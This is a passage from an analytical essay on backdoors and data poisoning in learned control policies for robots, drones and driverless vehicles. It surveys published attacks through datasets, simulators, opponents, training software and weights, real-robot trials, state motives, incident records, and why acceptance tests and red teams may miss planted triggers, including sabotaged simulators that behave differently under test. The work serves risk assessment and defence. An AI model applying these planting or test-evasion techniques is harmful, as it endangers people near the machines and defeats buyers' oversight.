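A saboteur could make such recordings without owning a robot, since each one reuses an existing image and instruction. Three recordings made up about 1% of the training set. If the same percentage is needed for a dataset as large as the LeRobot community dataset, a saboteur would have to contribute about 230 episodes. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether the number needed grows with the dataset or stays roughly constant. The trigger works only on machines that take instructions in words, such as a household or warehouse robot, and the saboteur must be able to get a word into the instruction.

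Planting a more elaborate behaviour takes more work. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) replaced five of 500 simulated demonstrations, again 1%. Each replacement was a full recording of the robot successfully carrying out the saboteur's task. The researchers had to produce each recording and check it by replaying it.

### Suppliers of practice opponents

Developers often train a policy against or alongside agents that someone else has trained. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, exploit this practice with an attack called SCAB (supply-chain backdoor). The saboteur supplies an agent that makes only legal moves and never touches the buyer's computer systems.

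Most of the time the supplied agent plays to win. Occasionally it stands still for four steps, which is the trigger, and then uses the state of the game to work out how the learner responds. If the learner makes the moves the saboteur wants, the agent loses on purpose until the learner has gained a set amount of reward. Otherwise it goes back to playing to win. The learner therefore learns the planted response through the buyer's own reward function.

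*Fox in the Henhouse*, in the version accepted by ICML in 2026, reports that corrupting 3% of the training data led to a peak success rate above 90% and cut the victim's returns by 80%. Both headline figures come from the favourable end of the results. Across three Atari games, two training algorithms and two types of network, Liu and colleagues measured success rates from 31% to 91%. The highest came from networks with memory, probably because the reward for the planted moves arrives many steps later. In Pong, no combination exceeded 48%.

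The drop in returns depends on how often an opponent uses the trigger. In the boxing game, the victim's average score fell from 83 to 13 when the opponent spent 30% of its time on the trigger, but only to 75 when it spent 5%. The attack was sometimes visible in normal play, where one poisoned Pong policy averaged 15.3 points, compared with 18.9 for a clean one.

The supplied agent also has to keep track of its own score and switch between behaviours, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge needs slightly more than a plain neural network. A buyer who accepts outside agents only as bare networks, with no code around them, would block the attack in the form they tested. A developer that trains only against its own earlier agents, as in the league Shield AI describes, does not face this risk from suppliers.

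### Simulator authors

A simulator's author can do more, because the simulator determines what happens after every action. Rathbun and colleagues, who call their attack Daze, assume that this author can neither see nor change the reward, because the buyer's own code computes it.

On a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation. If the policy responds with the action the saboteur wants, the simulator returns the same observation without the trigger, and the run continues normally. If the policy does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. When actions are continuous, this period lasts longer the further the policy's action was from the one the saboteur wanted.

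Suppose the ground vehicle in the yard is ten steps from the gate, with an expected return of about 87, when the trigger appears. If the vehicle takes the saboteur's action, it loses one step and its expected return falls to about 86. If it ignores the trigger, it makes eight random moves. If these leave it where it started, its expected return falls to about 76, and if they drive it into a crate, it loses 100 points as well. An algorithm that compares these outcomes over many episodes learns to take the saboteur's action whenever the trigger appears. The simulator's author can cause this without changing the reward function or knowing what it is.

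The punishment works only if random movement is worse than what the policy would have done by itself. Rathbun and colleagues therefore assume that an optimal policy satisfies the following in every state s:

V(s) > average of Q(s, a) over all possible actions a

Following the policy is strictly better than taking one random action and then following the policy, though this can fail in individual states, such as those where two routes are equally short. The attack should still work there, because moving at random soon takes the machine into a state where random movement does harm.

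In four Atari games, Daze reached success rates of 98% to nearly 100% with the trigger in 0.3% of steps. In three simulated robot tasks with a different training algorithm, TD3, it reached 99.5% or more with the trigger in 1% of steps. The length of the punishment mattered more than the frequency of the trigger. In a task that trains a one-legged robot to hop, raising the punishment setting from 1 to 16 increased success from 40% to 96% at the same poisoning rate. The poisoning rate also understates how much of the training the simulator disturbs, because it leaves out the random moves. These added 0.2% to 2.3% of steps in the tasks with continuous controls, so in the worst case more than 3% of steps were abnormal.

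Rathbun and colleagues then transferred two policies from simulation to real robots. A small wheeled robot had learned from depth-camera images to wait at an intersection until another robot had crossed. When the researchers hung a plus-shaped piece of foam in its view, it drove forward and hit the other robot. A larger robot, which had learned to carry a ball on a plate to a table, turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. For the real robots, the researchers reported videos and recorded speeds but no success rate over many trials, and the rooms closely matched the simulated ones. The results still show that a backdoor planted through a simulator can work on a real robot.

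A real simulator author might not be able to choose the planted action so well. The researchers built both the simulator and the task, so they knew that accelerating at an intersection would cause a crash. The author of a general-purpose simulator would have to choose an action without knowing what the buyer's machine was for. Full throttle is dangerous for many vehicles, but the same control value might open a valve on a different machine or do nothing.

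### Firms that hold or label recordings

A firm that stores or labels a dataset can alter every record in it. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) show that altering a small share of the records can sabotage imitation learning. Using recordings of a simulated racing car, they pasted a red square of 3 × 3 pixels into the corner of 5% of the frames in which the driver was accelerating, or 2.31% of all frames, and left the driver's actions unchanged. A network trained on the altered recordings accelerated in about 96% of frames containing the square, compared with 31% for a network trained on clean data. In normal driving, the sabotaged network scored 839 and the clean network 841.

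Every recorded action was the driver's own, so an examiner who checked each one against the road would find nothing wrong. The examiner would have to inspect the pixels and notice that the same mark appeared only when the car was accelerating.

The damage depended heavily on when the trigger appeared. Kalra and colleagues limited themselves to showing the square 100 times during a drive. Showing it at random moments reduced the average score from 833 to 795, but showing it only when the network was almost certain that some other action was right reduced the score to about −4,700. A saboteur who can show a trigger only briefly could therefore still cause a crash by choosing when to show it, such as at a sharp bend.

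In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) modelled the saboteur as an outside firm that labels driving data and has no control over the training. They point out that developers of driverless cars routinely use such firms. The trigger was a manoeuvre by other vehicles, such as two cars passing the victim car at once, one on each side, and the planted response was a sudden left turn or sudden braking. They poisoned 10% of the data, changing the recorded actions and rewards, and added an equal number of examples that almost matched the trigger, such as only one car passing, in which the victim drove normally. Without these added examples, the victim often swerved when the trigger was absent.

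On the easiest simulated roads, the best of the three algorithms completed every journey without the trigger and none with the two-car trigger. The attack worked less well on imitation learning. On the hardest roads, the trigger made the imitation policy stray about twelve times as far from a clean policy's path, but did not make it fail more often (31% of journeys with the trigger, 35% without).

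The labelling firm in this experiment also had more access than labelling requires. A labeller marks cars and lanes in a recording and does not need to change the driver's recorded actions or rewards. A developer can prevent this particular attack by keeping its own copy of the actions and rewards and accepting only the labels back. That would not stop a firm that collected the recordings itself. The companies that train drone software on Ukrainian battlefield footage depend on recordings that others made.

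### Pretrained parts, software and finished weights

A buyer who trains a policy on its own clean data may still start from a component that someone else trained. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studies one such component, the world model, which is a learned simulator. A world model turns a camera image into a compact internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action. The buyer can train a controller on these predictions, using its own reward.

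Riaño and colleagues altered a world model so that any image containing the trigger produced one chosen internal state. From that state, the model predicted that the saboteur's action would keep things stable and that every other action would lead to a dead end. Ordinary images sometimes produced the same state, so normal training started from that state too, and the buyer's controller learned the saboteur's action without encountering the trigger. In the strongest cases, the controller later took that action at every step where the trigger appeared.

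The method was tested only in simulation. The saboteur must also know in advance what kind of controller the buyer will attach, because a controller that plans by searching needs a different attack from one that learns a policy. Success in normal use stayed at about 75% or above, and a rate near 75% might make a buyer suspicious. Even so, a buyer could not protect itself by checking its own data and training code, because the fault would already be in the file it downloaded.

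Saboteurs can also corrupt a policy through its training software. Vyas and colleagues planted malicious code in the rollout buffer, the part of a training program that stores recent observations, actions and rewards until the next update. Few developers look inside it. When the altered buffer detects a small white mark in the image, it changes the rewards so that the policy learns the saboteur's response. Retraining from scratch does not help, because the new policy's training data passes through the same buffer. In three of the six Atari games tested, the policy took the target action in 97% to 100% of triggered steps, but in the other three it did so in only 23% to 31%.

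Their second attack alters a policy after training by adjusting some of the weights so that a chosen pattern in the image forces a chosen action. This takes minutes of computing time and no training data. In the same six games, it succeeded in 99% to 100% of triggered steps, and the altered policies kept between 85% and 100% of their normal performance. Anyone who handles the file between the training computer and the machine could do this, as could someone who uploads an altered copy of a popular model to a public repository under a similar name. It is the easiest of these attacks to prevent. If the developer signs the weights when training ends and the operator checks the signature before loading them, the altered file fails the check. The U.S. Air Force, which plans to run one company's software on another company's drone, will depend on that check each time a file is transferred.

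Several of these studies also tried existing defences and found that they did not reliably stop the attack.

### Insiders

An engineer who runs the training can use any of these methods and also change the reward directly. TrojAI's evaluation team had this level of access in LavaWorld. A cloud company that rents out the training computers may have similar access, and so may an intruder who steals an engineer's password.

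Frequent updates, like those Shield AI made between test flights, make sabotage easier for an insider. A developer working at that speed makes many legitimate changes to rewards and simulator settings, so a small dishonest one would not stand out, and colleagues have only hours to review each change.

Insiders also weaken most forms of audit. They may sign the files themselves, in which case a valid signature proves only that the file has not changed since an insider approved it. An outside party that reproduces the training would detect secretly edited weights, but not a poisoned simulator or dataset that the insider had recorded as genuine. To detect that, someone other than the insider has to examine the simulator or dataset itself.

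### Whether the attacks assume too much

Sceptics can object that much of the older research showed very little about real risk, because it gave the saboteur almost total control. In the TrojDRL attack, the saboteur must be able to read and change both the policy's observations and its rewards during training. In BackdooRL, the saboteur builds the victim's policy. SleeperNets, another attack, may require malicious software with direct access to the training computer's memory. Liu and colleagues argue that a saboteur with so much control would not need to attack.

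That last step wrongly assumes that whoever controls the training also controls the machine. An engineer at a software company may have complete access to a policy this year but no access to the aircraft that will run it in five years. A backdoor is valuable to such a person because it remains after their access ends. The older assumptions were therefore realistic for insiders.

The objection was a good one for outsiders, and the newer attacks overcome much of it. Rathbun and colleagues note that TrojDRL, SleeperNets and a third earlier attack would fail if the saboteur had no access to the rewards, whereas Daze works without that access. Liu and colleagues compared SCAB with two older methods in the boxing game. TrojDRL triggered the planted response 99% of the time and BackdooRL 94%, while SCAB reached 91% with only an opponent's normal access. That was SCAB's best case, however, and its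 success rate was much lower in most of the other combinations.

Some of the new attacks assume more access than others. The training library by Vyas and colleagues reads observations and changes rewards just as TrojDRL does, and is more realistic only because the buyer installs it voluntarily. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack on language models that use software tools. The saboteur must both poison an early stage of training and run a server that stays reachable throughout the later RL stage. According to the paper, this combination is hard to obtain in practice.

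To exploit most backdoors in control policies, a saboteur must gain access to the training and later present the trigger to the machine. The difficulty of the second step depends on the setting. Anyone can stand beside a road that driverless taxis use, and an enemy pilot can choose how to manoeuvre in front of a drone. Presenting the trigger is harder at a chemical plant, where it would have to appear in the readings of sensors inside the fence.

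The researchers also installed the poisoned input themselves in every experiment, so they skipped the step of getting a buyer to adopt it. A saboteur would have to write a simulator good enough for a defence company to choose, or contribute to a dataset that a developer later happens to use. Attackers managed this step with ordinary software in the torchtriton and xz incidents, and the xz attacker did so by first becoming a trusted maintainer. An attacker who did the same with a robotics simulator would reach every company that trained policies in it, but would have little control over which companies those were.

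## Whether sabotage works outside the laboratory

Most backdoor experiments have used Atari games or simulated robots, where researchers can write the trigger directly into the numbers the policy receives. On a real machine, those numbers come from sensors, and someone nearby can influence only some of them.

The ground vehicle's example trigger, a laser distance longer than the yard, is easy to write into training data, but no ordinary object could produce that reading after training. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a trigger outside the normal range of observations has to enter between the sensor and the network. Anyone who can insert a reading there on a working vehicle already has access to its electronics and could probably cause a crash without a backdoor.

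### A patch on the floor

Many mobile robots combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances by laser, and odometry, which estimates the robot's own movement. A saboteur can put a printed pattern in front of the camera but cannot control the other sensor readings, which depend on the robot's position, movement and surroundings. The policy responds to the image and these readings together, so a pattern that works in the middle of a room may fail beside a wall.

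In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University measured this effect on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in research laboratories. Its policy received a colour image of 84 × 84 pixels and 36 lidar distances, and returned a forward speed and a turning rate. The researchers trained every policy in a simulator and then ran it on the real robot, which had to reach a goal in an indoor space with fixed obstacles. The trigger was a small printed patch on the floor along the route. It was meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, drive straight on towards an obstacle, or stop.

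The new attack starts from a clean policy and retrains it. A second neural network, which generates images, produces many variants of the patch, so the policy learns to respond to a range of patches under many lidar readings. The attack also varies each patch's size, brightness and viewing angle and sometimes hides part of it, to imitate what a real camera would record. It poisons only the 5% of steps that most influence training, or 102 steps in each round of 2,048. These are the steps with the largest advantage, positive or negative. A step's advantage is the return that followed it minus V, the return expected at that point.

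For comparison, the team ran three older attacks with the same poisoning rate, network type and variations in the patch's appearance. They repeated the experiment with two training algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). The table shows the share of real trials without a patch in which the robot reached the goal, and the share with a patch in which it behaved as the attacker intended.

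| Policy | PPO, reached goal | PPO, obeyed patch | TRPO, reached goal | TRPO, obeyed patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| New attack | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

BadRL had reached 100% success in four Atari games but lost almost half of that on a real robot. The new attack recovered most of the loss. When the team replaced the varied patches with a single fixed one, the attack's success under PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. It fell to 56.7% without the changes in size, brightness and angle, and to 51.6% when the team chose the poisoned steps at random. Tripling the poisoning rate to 15% raised success only to 89.4%, and the robot then reached its goal in just 81.6% of trials without the patch.

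The experiment used one small robot, with a top speed of 0.22 metres per second, in one kind of indoor space where nothing else moved. The team do not report the number of trials, so the percentages could be less precise than they look.

The new attack also needs more access than the team's description of the saboteur implies. The team describes a saboteur who can only add patches to a small share of the training images, but after each ordinary update of the weights, the published algorithm makes a second one that pushes the policy directly towards the chosen speed and turning rate. A firm that supplied only images could not do this. The 83.5% figure therefore applies to an insider, or to someone who retrains the finished policy before delivery, which took the team four to five hours on one graphics card. The second update may also account for part of the lead over the older attacks.

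### Robot arms

Experiments on real robot arms have had mixed results. *AttackVLA* (2025) tested two backdoor attacks on an arm that takes written instructions. One succeeded in 20% of trials and the other in 50%, both lower rates than in simulation.

The physical test in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* used two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones, and the trigger was an extra blue cup on the table. When the cup was there, the arm was supposed to ignore its instructions and put the cup on a white plate, which it did in 46 of 80 trials. Without the cup, the arm failed at its proper task in 32 of 80 trials (40%), already too often for most factories to buy it. The trigger raised that to 72 of 80 (90%).

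*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports better results for the saboteur. Five poisoned recordings, a tenth of the training set, taught an arm to drop a screw in mid-lift when a common workshop object was in view. In the best cases, the arm did both its normal job and the saboteur's in ten out of ten trials each. Some other demonstrations assume conditions too favourable to the attacker to be much use for judging risk. For example, *When Attention Betrays* (2026) poisoned 30% of the training data to create a firmly planted backdoor on which to test a defence.

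### Triggers made of ordinary objects and movements

A flat patch does not change the lidar readings, so a saboteur who uses one as the trigger depends on the camera alone. If the trigger is an arrangement of solid objects, the lidar measures it too.

The TrojAI programme trained a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium to reach a green circle and avoid a red one while blocks representing bystanders wandered around. A backdoor makes the car head for the red circle when two blocks flank it. To plant it, the trainers held two blocks at a fixed distance and fixed angles from the car and swapped the rewards for the two circles. Blocks that move with the car keep the same few lidar readings nearly constant wherever it goes, so the saboteur gets almost the same effect as by editing the lidar data.

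According to Ashcraft and colleagues, the sabotaged policies reached the green circle in 98% of normal trials and the red circle in 98% of trials with the block formation. Clean policies drove to the red circle in only 3% to 4% of trials with the formation, so the blocks alone did not cause the error. The team tried to sabotage 240 networks, and 239 learned the planted response well enough to pass a 95% threshold.

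Other natural triggers were much harder to teach. In the version of LavaWorld with randomly placed lava, where the triggers were patterns such as a cross, only 99 of 741 networks passed the same threshold for the planted response. All 496 clean networks learned the normal task. An insider can rerun the training until a backdoor works, but someone who has slipped poisoned data to a buyer depends on the buyer's own training run and would probably never find out whether the backdoor worked.

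The saboteur also has to choose a pattern that rarely comes up by chance. In a task with coloured walls, Ashcraft and colleagues used a sequence of nine squares in six possible colours. A given sequence appears at random about once in ten million episodes, compared with once in 216 for a sequence of three squares. The policies still often misbehaved when the walls merely resembled the trigger, so the team had to add training episodes with near matches, as Chen and colleagues did for their trigger of two cars passing at once. Near matches are common in real traffic, so a poorly trained backdoor of this kind could be discovered within days.

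Ashcraft and colleagues call their environments toy problems and leave open whether such backdoors would carry over to real machines. Chen and colleagues also worked only in simulation. The triggers that would be easiest to use on a road or in the air therefore have the least physical evidence that they work.

### How much the experiments prove

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that they matter outside the laboratory. The researchers chose the robot, the task, the trigger and the lighting. Success usually fell when an attack moved from simulation to hardware, and an outdoor machine also has to cope with rain, dirt, darkness and other traffic. None of these experiments involved an aircraft, a full-size vehicle or an industrial plant. A saboteur outside the company cannot test the attack on the buyer's machine, and the next software update may remove the backdoor without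 the saboteur knowing, so a military planner would hesitate to rely on it.

However, developers work hard to make behaviour learned in a simulator work on a real machine, and this also helps a backdoor carry over, because a backdoor is learned behaviour too. The Have Remy project trained its agents in simple, randomised simulations, and they flew a real jet. On the TurtleBot3, similar randomisation of the patch's appearance made the attack much more reliable. The research is also very young. Rathbun and colleagues believe that their robots, described in February 2026, were the first real ones to do harm because of an RL backdoor.

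A saboteur may not need high reliability. If a robot ignores the trigger, it drives on and nobody learns that anything was wrong, so the saboteur can try again. At TrojDRL's 34.5% success rate, four independent attempts would give an 82% chance of at least one success. Even an attack with a 20% success rate could disable many machines at once in a fleet with identical weights.

Those who believe sabotage works outside the laboratory have the better case for slow ground robots, where planted behaviour works on real hardware. Road vehicles are probably vulnerable too, because they use the same kinds of sensor and training, but nobody has published a test on one. For combat aircraft and industrial plant, the third premise of the argument, that planted behaviour works on a real machine, is still an extrapolation.

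### Why a state might do it

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues for American sabotage of Chinese and Russian military AI in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published on Articles of War, a website on the law of armed conflict hosted by West Point. The article gives his own view, not official policy. He argues that poisoning is cheap for the attacker and expensive for the defender, and that US law on covert action already allows it if the president approves and Congress is notified. He thinks using an engineer inside the rival's programme would be the riskiest way to deliver it but the most likely to succeed. He describes a backdoor that activates only under specific conditions as the ultimate goal.

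Conti also thinks suspicion alone can help the saboteur, because commanders who distrust their AI may go back to slower human decisions even if most of their systems are clean. He adds that the United States is itself exposed, because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign datasets.

His legal advice happens to favour backdoors over cruder damage. To limit harm to civilians, he recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He also warns that if a corrupted system killed civilians, the rival could blame the United States.

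Timing also makes data poisoning attractive. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the legal scholar Samuel White points out that a state would normally poison data in peacetime, long before the harm appears. Blowing up a bridge has an immediate and visible effect, which makes it easier to classify in law and to answer politically. The law of armed conflict applies once a conflict exists, so it mostly does not cover the earlier poisoning, and White thinks other bodies of law fill this gap poorly. He also warns that militaries and civilian organisations share datasets, so the damage may spread far beyond the intended target. The same would be true of a simulator shared by a drone company and a warehouse robot company.

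Other writers treat data corruption as a normal part of strategic planning. Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* examines whether a hypothetical American operation to corrupt China's AI data would break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, and concludes that the answer depends on the operation's purpose. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) write that growing military reliance on AI analysis makes data corruption a possible strategy. INSS, an Israeli security research institute, calls data poisoning a major strategic vulnerability.

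Nearly all this writing is about systems that recognise targets, analyse intelligence or advise commanders. The reasoning also applies to control policies, since a drone that turns away at a signal is at least as useful to an enemy as a misleading report. But these are arguments that states should or might poison data, and they provide little evidence about whether any state does.

### The record of incidents

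As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone sabotaging the training of a control policy in service. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers in neural networks in general "are not currently being seen in the wild". They report that tests of public model repositories with TrojAI's detectors had found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, but add that this does not guarantee safety.

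In related incidents, attackers have uploaded models to a public repository with malicious code in the files, and spammers have tried to retrain Gmail's filter gradually by manipulating the messages it learns from. The malicious code runs on the user's computer and has nothing to do with what the network learned. The closest case to training-time sabotage involved an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who allegedly disrupted the training of a model by altering code. Reese and colleagues' account of the incident mentions neither a backdoor nor a machine that the model controlled.

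Governments have also begun to accuse each other's citizens of data poisoning. China Military Online's *Beware of "data poisoning" by Japanese right-wing forces* (2026) alleges that Japanese groups used government money to feed false accounts of the Second World War into chatbots' training data. Even if accurate, the allegation concerns propaganda rather than the control of machines.

### Why there may be no known cases

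The simplest explanation for the lack of known attacks is that there have been none. Until recently there were few learned control policies in service to attack, and most military ones are still in trials. An enemy who had sabotaged a combat drone would also have little reason to trigger the sabotage before a war.

Secrecy could hide some cases. An air force that discovered a backdoor in its own drones would have strong reasons not to disclose it, and so would the state that planted it. Other cases might go unrecognised, because the owner of a drone that crashes behind enemy lines cannot examine the wreckage, and investigators who do have the wreckage could mistake a planted response for an ordinary fault in the policy.

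It is also unclear how hard anyone is looking for such sabotage. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the detection tools the Pentagon pays for are designed to spot fake images, video and audio, and that it is unclear whether the department has already encountered poisoned models in its own systems. DARPA regards the operational risk as largely unknown.

The lack of known cases is good evidence that sabotage is not common, but very weak evidence that it has never happened. To take some invented figures, if a planted backdoor has a one in five chance of having been used by now, investigators have a one in ten chance of recognising it, and the owner has an even chance of making the discovery public, then each sabotaged policy has a 1% chance of becoming a known case. If ten such policies were in service, there would still be about a 90% chance of hearing of none. If there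 were a thousand, it would be almost impossible not to hear of at least one.

The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against sabotage in driverless taxis than in military drones. Driverless taxis operate in public, record what their sensors detect and attract investigators when they crash, so a pattern of strange failures would be hard to hide. Such a pattern in military drones would be much less likely to be recognised or made public.

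Attackers may refrain from training-time sabotage mainly because easier methods exist. Jamming a drone's radio link works immediately, affects drones from many manufacturers and requires no access to anyone's training. Camouflage and decoys can fool a recogniser that nobody has sabotaged, and an ordinary computer intrusion can shut down a plant without touching its control policy. A state with these options has little reason to spend years placing an engineer in a rival's laboratory. This could change because a drone with learned guidance has no radio link for the enemy to jam on the last stretch of its flight, which makes sabotaging its training more attractive.

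## What acceptance tests can show

An air force cannot wait for the first confirmed case of sabotage before deciding whether to accept a drone. Buyers usually base that decision on acceptance tests. They run the finished policy many times under conditions they choose and count the failures. The fourth premise of the argument for taking sabotage seriously is that these tests can miss planted behaviour. Judging that premise requires knowing what a buyer can conclude from a clean test record.

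### The rule of three

Suppose the engineers send the ground vehicle across the yard n times and it never hits a crate. If every run has the same probability of failure, p, and no run affects another, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want the failure rate at which so good a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any failure rate above 3/n, a clean record of n runs would occur less than one time in twenty. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because none of their patients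 has had a complication yet.

If a policy completes ten thousand test runs without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. This figure comes from the rule of three, an approximation that divides three by the number of runs. By the same rule, showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes 3,000 tests without a failure. The documentation for `reliability`, a software library for engineers, gives 2,995. A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to about 4,740.

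A rate of 0.03% can still matter in a large fleet. If 1,000 drones each flew 100 times a year, it would allow 30 failures a year. But a long clean record rules out many problems, including a badly specified reward, poisoning that makes the policy worse at everything, and a backdoor triggered by common sights.

### A trigger that the tests never contain

The rule of three limits the failure rate under the conditions of the tests. Let q be the share of runs that contain a trigger, a the probability that the policy misbehaves when the trigger is present, and f the failure rate without it. Then:

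Overall failure rate = (1 − q) × f + q × a

If acceptance tests never contain the trigger, they measure only the policy's failure rate without it, however many runs the buyer pays for. Suppose a policy fails in one in 100,000 runs without the trigger and in 97% of runs with it. It would have about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 test runs without a failure, which would put the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 0.03%. That bound would be correct for runs without the trigger. In service, however, the saboteur decides when the trigger appears, and 97% of the vehicles that encountered it would then fail.

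By the same reasoning, passing the tests should do little to change a buyer's estimate of the risk of sabotage. If the buyer put the chance of a backdoor at 1% before the tests, and a backdoored policy was as likely to pass as a clean one, the estimate should still be 1% afterwards.

Testing does limit the saboteur's choice of trigger. In Ashcraft and colleagues' task with coloured walls, 10,000 random test episodes would contain a given three-wall sequence about 46 times. The chance that they would contain a given nine-wall sequence is only about 0.1%, and the buyer would need about 30 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it. A saboteur who knows roughly how the buyer tests can choose a trigger that is too rare to turn up in the tests, or one that the test range cannot produce. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which invited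 companies to bid for work on attacking military AI, describes such a case, in which an intruder alters the data used to retrain a vehicle's perception so that the vehicle does badly in one particular environment but still does well on test ranges.

### Testing in the simulator that trained the policy

Real trials are slow. If one run takes 20 minutes, including the time to reset the vehicle, and the vehicle works day and night, the rule of three gives the following:

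| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below | Time on one real vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 4 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 20 weeks |

The record also applies only to the weights the buyer tested, and developers change weights often. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that RACER's off-road software can adapt a model to a new environment in about a day, where earlier vehicles often needed weeks of retraining. In one day, a single vehicle could complete 72 runs, which would put the failure rate below about 4% if none failed. Buyers therefore have a strong reason to do most of their testing in a simulator, and the available simulator is often the one used to train the policy.

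The rule of three is valid only if the runs are independent and have a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. Simulated runs can easily break both conditions. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 20 yard layouts, each repeated 500 times. If the policy always gives the same response to the same readings and the simulator adds no variation, the 500 runs of one layout are copies of a single run. The buyer then has only 20 distinct runs, and can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Even this bound holds only if the 20 layouts are a random sample of the places where the vehicle will work.

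Varying the layouts does not remove errors that all the runs share. If the simulator makes wet grass less slippery than it really is, the policy learns to brake on the wrong surface, and every test repeats the error. A million more runs would measure the failure rate in the simulator more precisely, but the rate on real wet grass could be ten times higher.

Testing in a sabotaged simulator is worse, because a policy that the simulator backdoored can score higher than a clean one. In a simulator that contains Rathbun and colleagues' attack, ignoring the trigger causes random movements, which would lower a clean policy's score, while a backdoored policy would lose almost nothing. The simulator's author could also leave the trigger out during tests. Tests are easy to recognise if the buyer trains with hundreds of copies of the simulator at once and tests with one. Volkswagen similarly programmed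 its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests.

Running the tests in a second simulator, developed independently of the first, deals with much of this. It would reveal a policy that relied on the first simulator's mistakes, though some policies would also fail there for harmless reasons. The buyer could also train a policy in the second simulator and run it in the first, where unexplained bursts of random movement would be a warning sign. Neither check would find a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the second simulator, so someone also has to search for the trigger itself.

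### What a red team adds

A red team acts as an attacker with the owner's permission. It looks for the conditions in which the policy does worst instead of sampling ordinary conditions.

Guessing the trigger is the method that takes the least effort. The saboteur must be able to present the trigger, and it should seldom occur by chance, which narrows the list of candidates. The team might try odd signs, patterns on the road and unusual manoeuvres by nearby cars for a driverless taxi, or particular turns by an opposing aircraft for a combat drone. A guess need not be exact unless the saboteur trained the policy to ignore near matches.

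The team can also use a program to search for inputs that change the policy's behaviour sharply. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) describes "computational red teams" that generate such inputs. The simplest version takes an ordinary observation s and looks for a small change d that maximises the difference between π(s + d) and π(s). It tries many random changes, keeps the ones that move the steering most, and varies those further. The search is faster if the team has the policy's weights.

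This search works well on simple triggers. If the team tries 100 values for each of the yard vehicle's sixteen laser readings, including some longer than the yard, it can test every change to a single reading in 1,600 trials. That would find the example trigger in seconds. If the trigger depended on eight readings at once, there would be about 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer testing a million a second would need about four million years. The search could be much faster if the policy reacted slightly to half the trigger, because the program could then find the rest step by step. This doesn't work if the policy reacts only to the complete trigger. Triggers made up of a sequence of events are even harder to find, because order and timing add more combinations.

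A team that attacks the whole vehicle can find weaknesses that these searches miss, such as a radio link that lets an outsider alter the sensor readings, or a poorly guarded store of training data. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises the red-teaming of generative AI for looking mainly at flaws in the model and overlooking the system around it. A team that can attack both the model and the system is hard to staff. *AI Integrity* (2026), which calls for government-led red-teaming of leading AI companies, observes that people who are good at breaking into networks usually lack expertise in attacking machine learning, while machine learning specialists may have no experience of imitating a hostile state's hackers.

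When a red team finds no backdoor, how much that should reassure a buyer depends on how likely the team was to find one if it existed, which the buyer can measure. Suppose a separate group plants backdoors in 30 copies of the policy and mixes them with clean copies. If the red team finds all 30, the rule of three suggests that it misses at most about 10% of backdoors of that kind. A buyer who saw a 1% chance of such a backdoor in the delivered policy could then lower that to about 0.1% if the team found nothing there. The estimate may not apply to real sabotage, because the group can plant only triggers it has thought of, and a saboteur may have thought of others.

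### SABER

DARPA's SABER programme is the most direct attempt so far to red-team military vehicles that depend on AI. Its manager, US Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers know several ways to attack such systems but have not fully explored how an enemy could combine them to do real harm. The programme's solicitation describes laboratory results as an upper bound on what an attack can do, because researchers usually gave the attacker full access to the model and complete control over its input. DARPA wants to know how close an attacker could get to that bound in the field.

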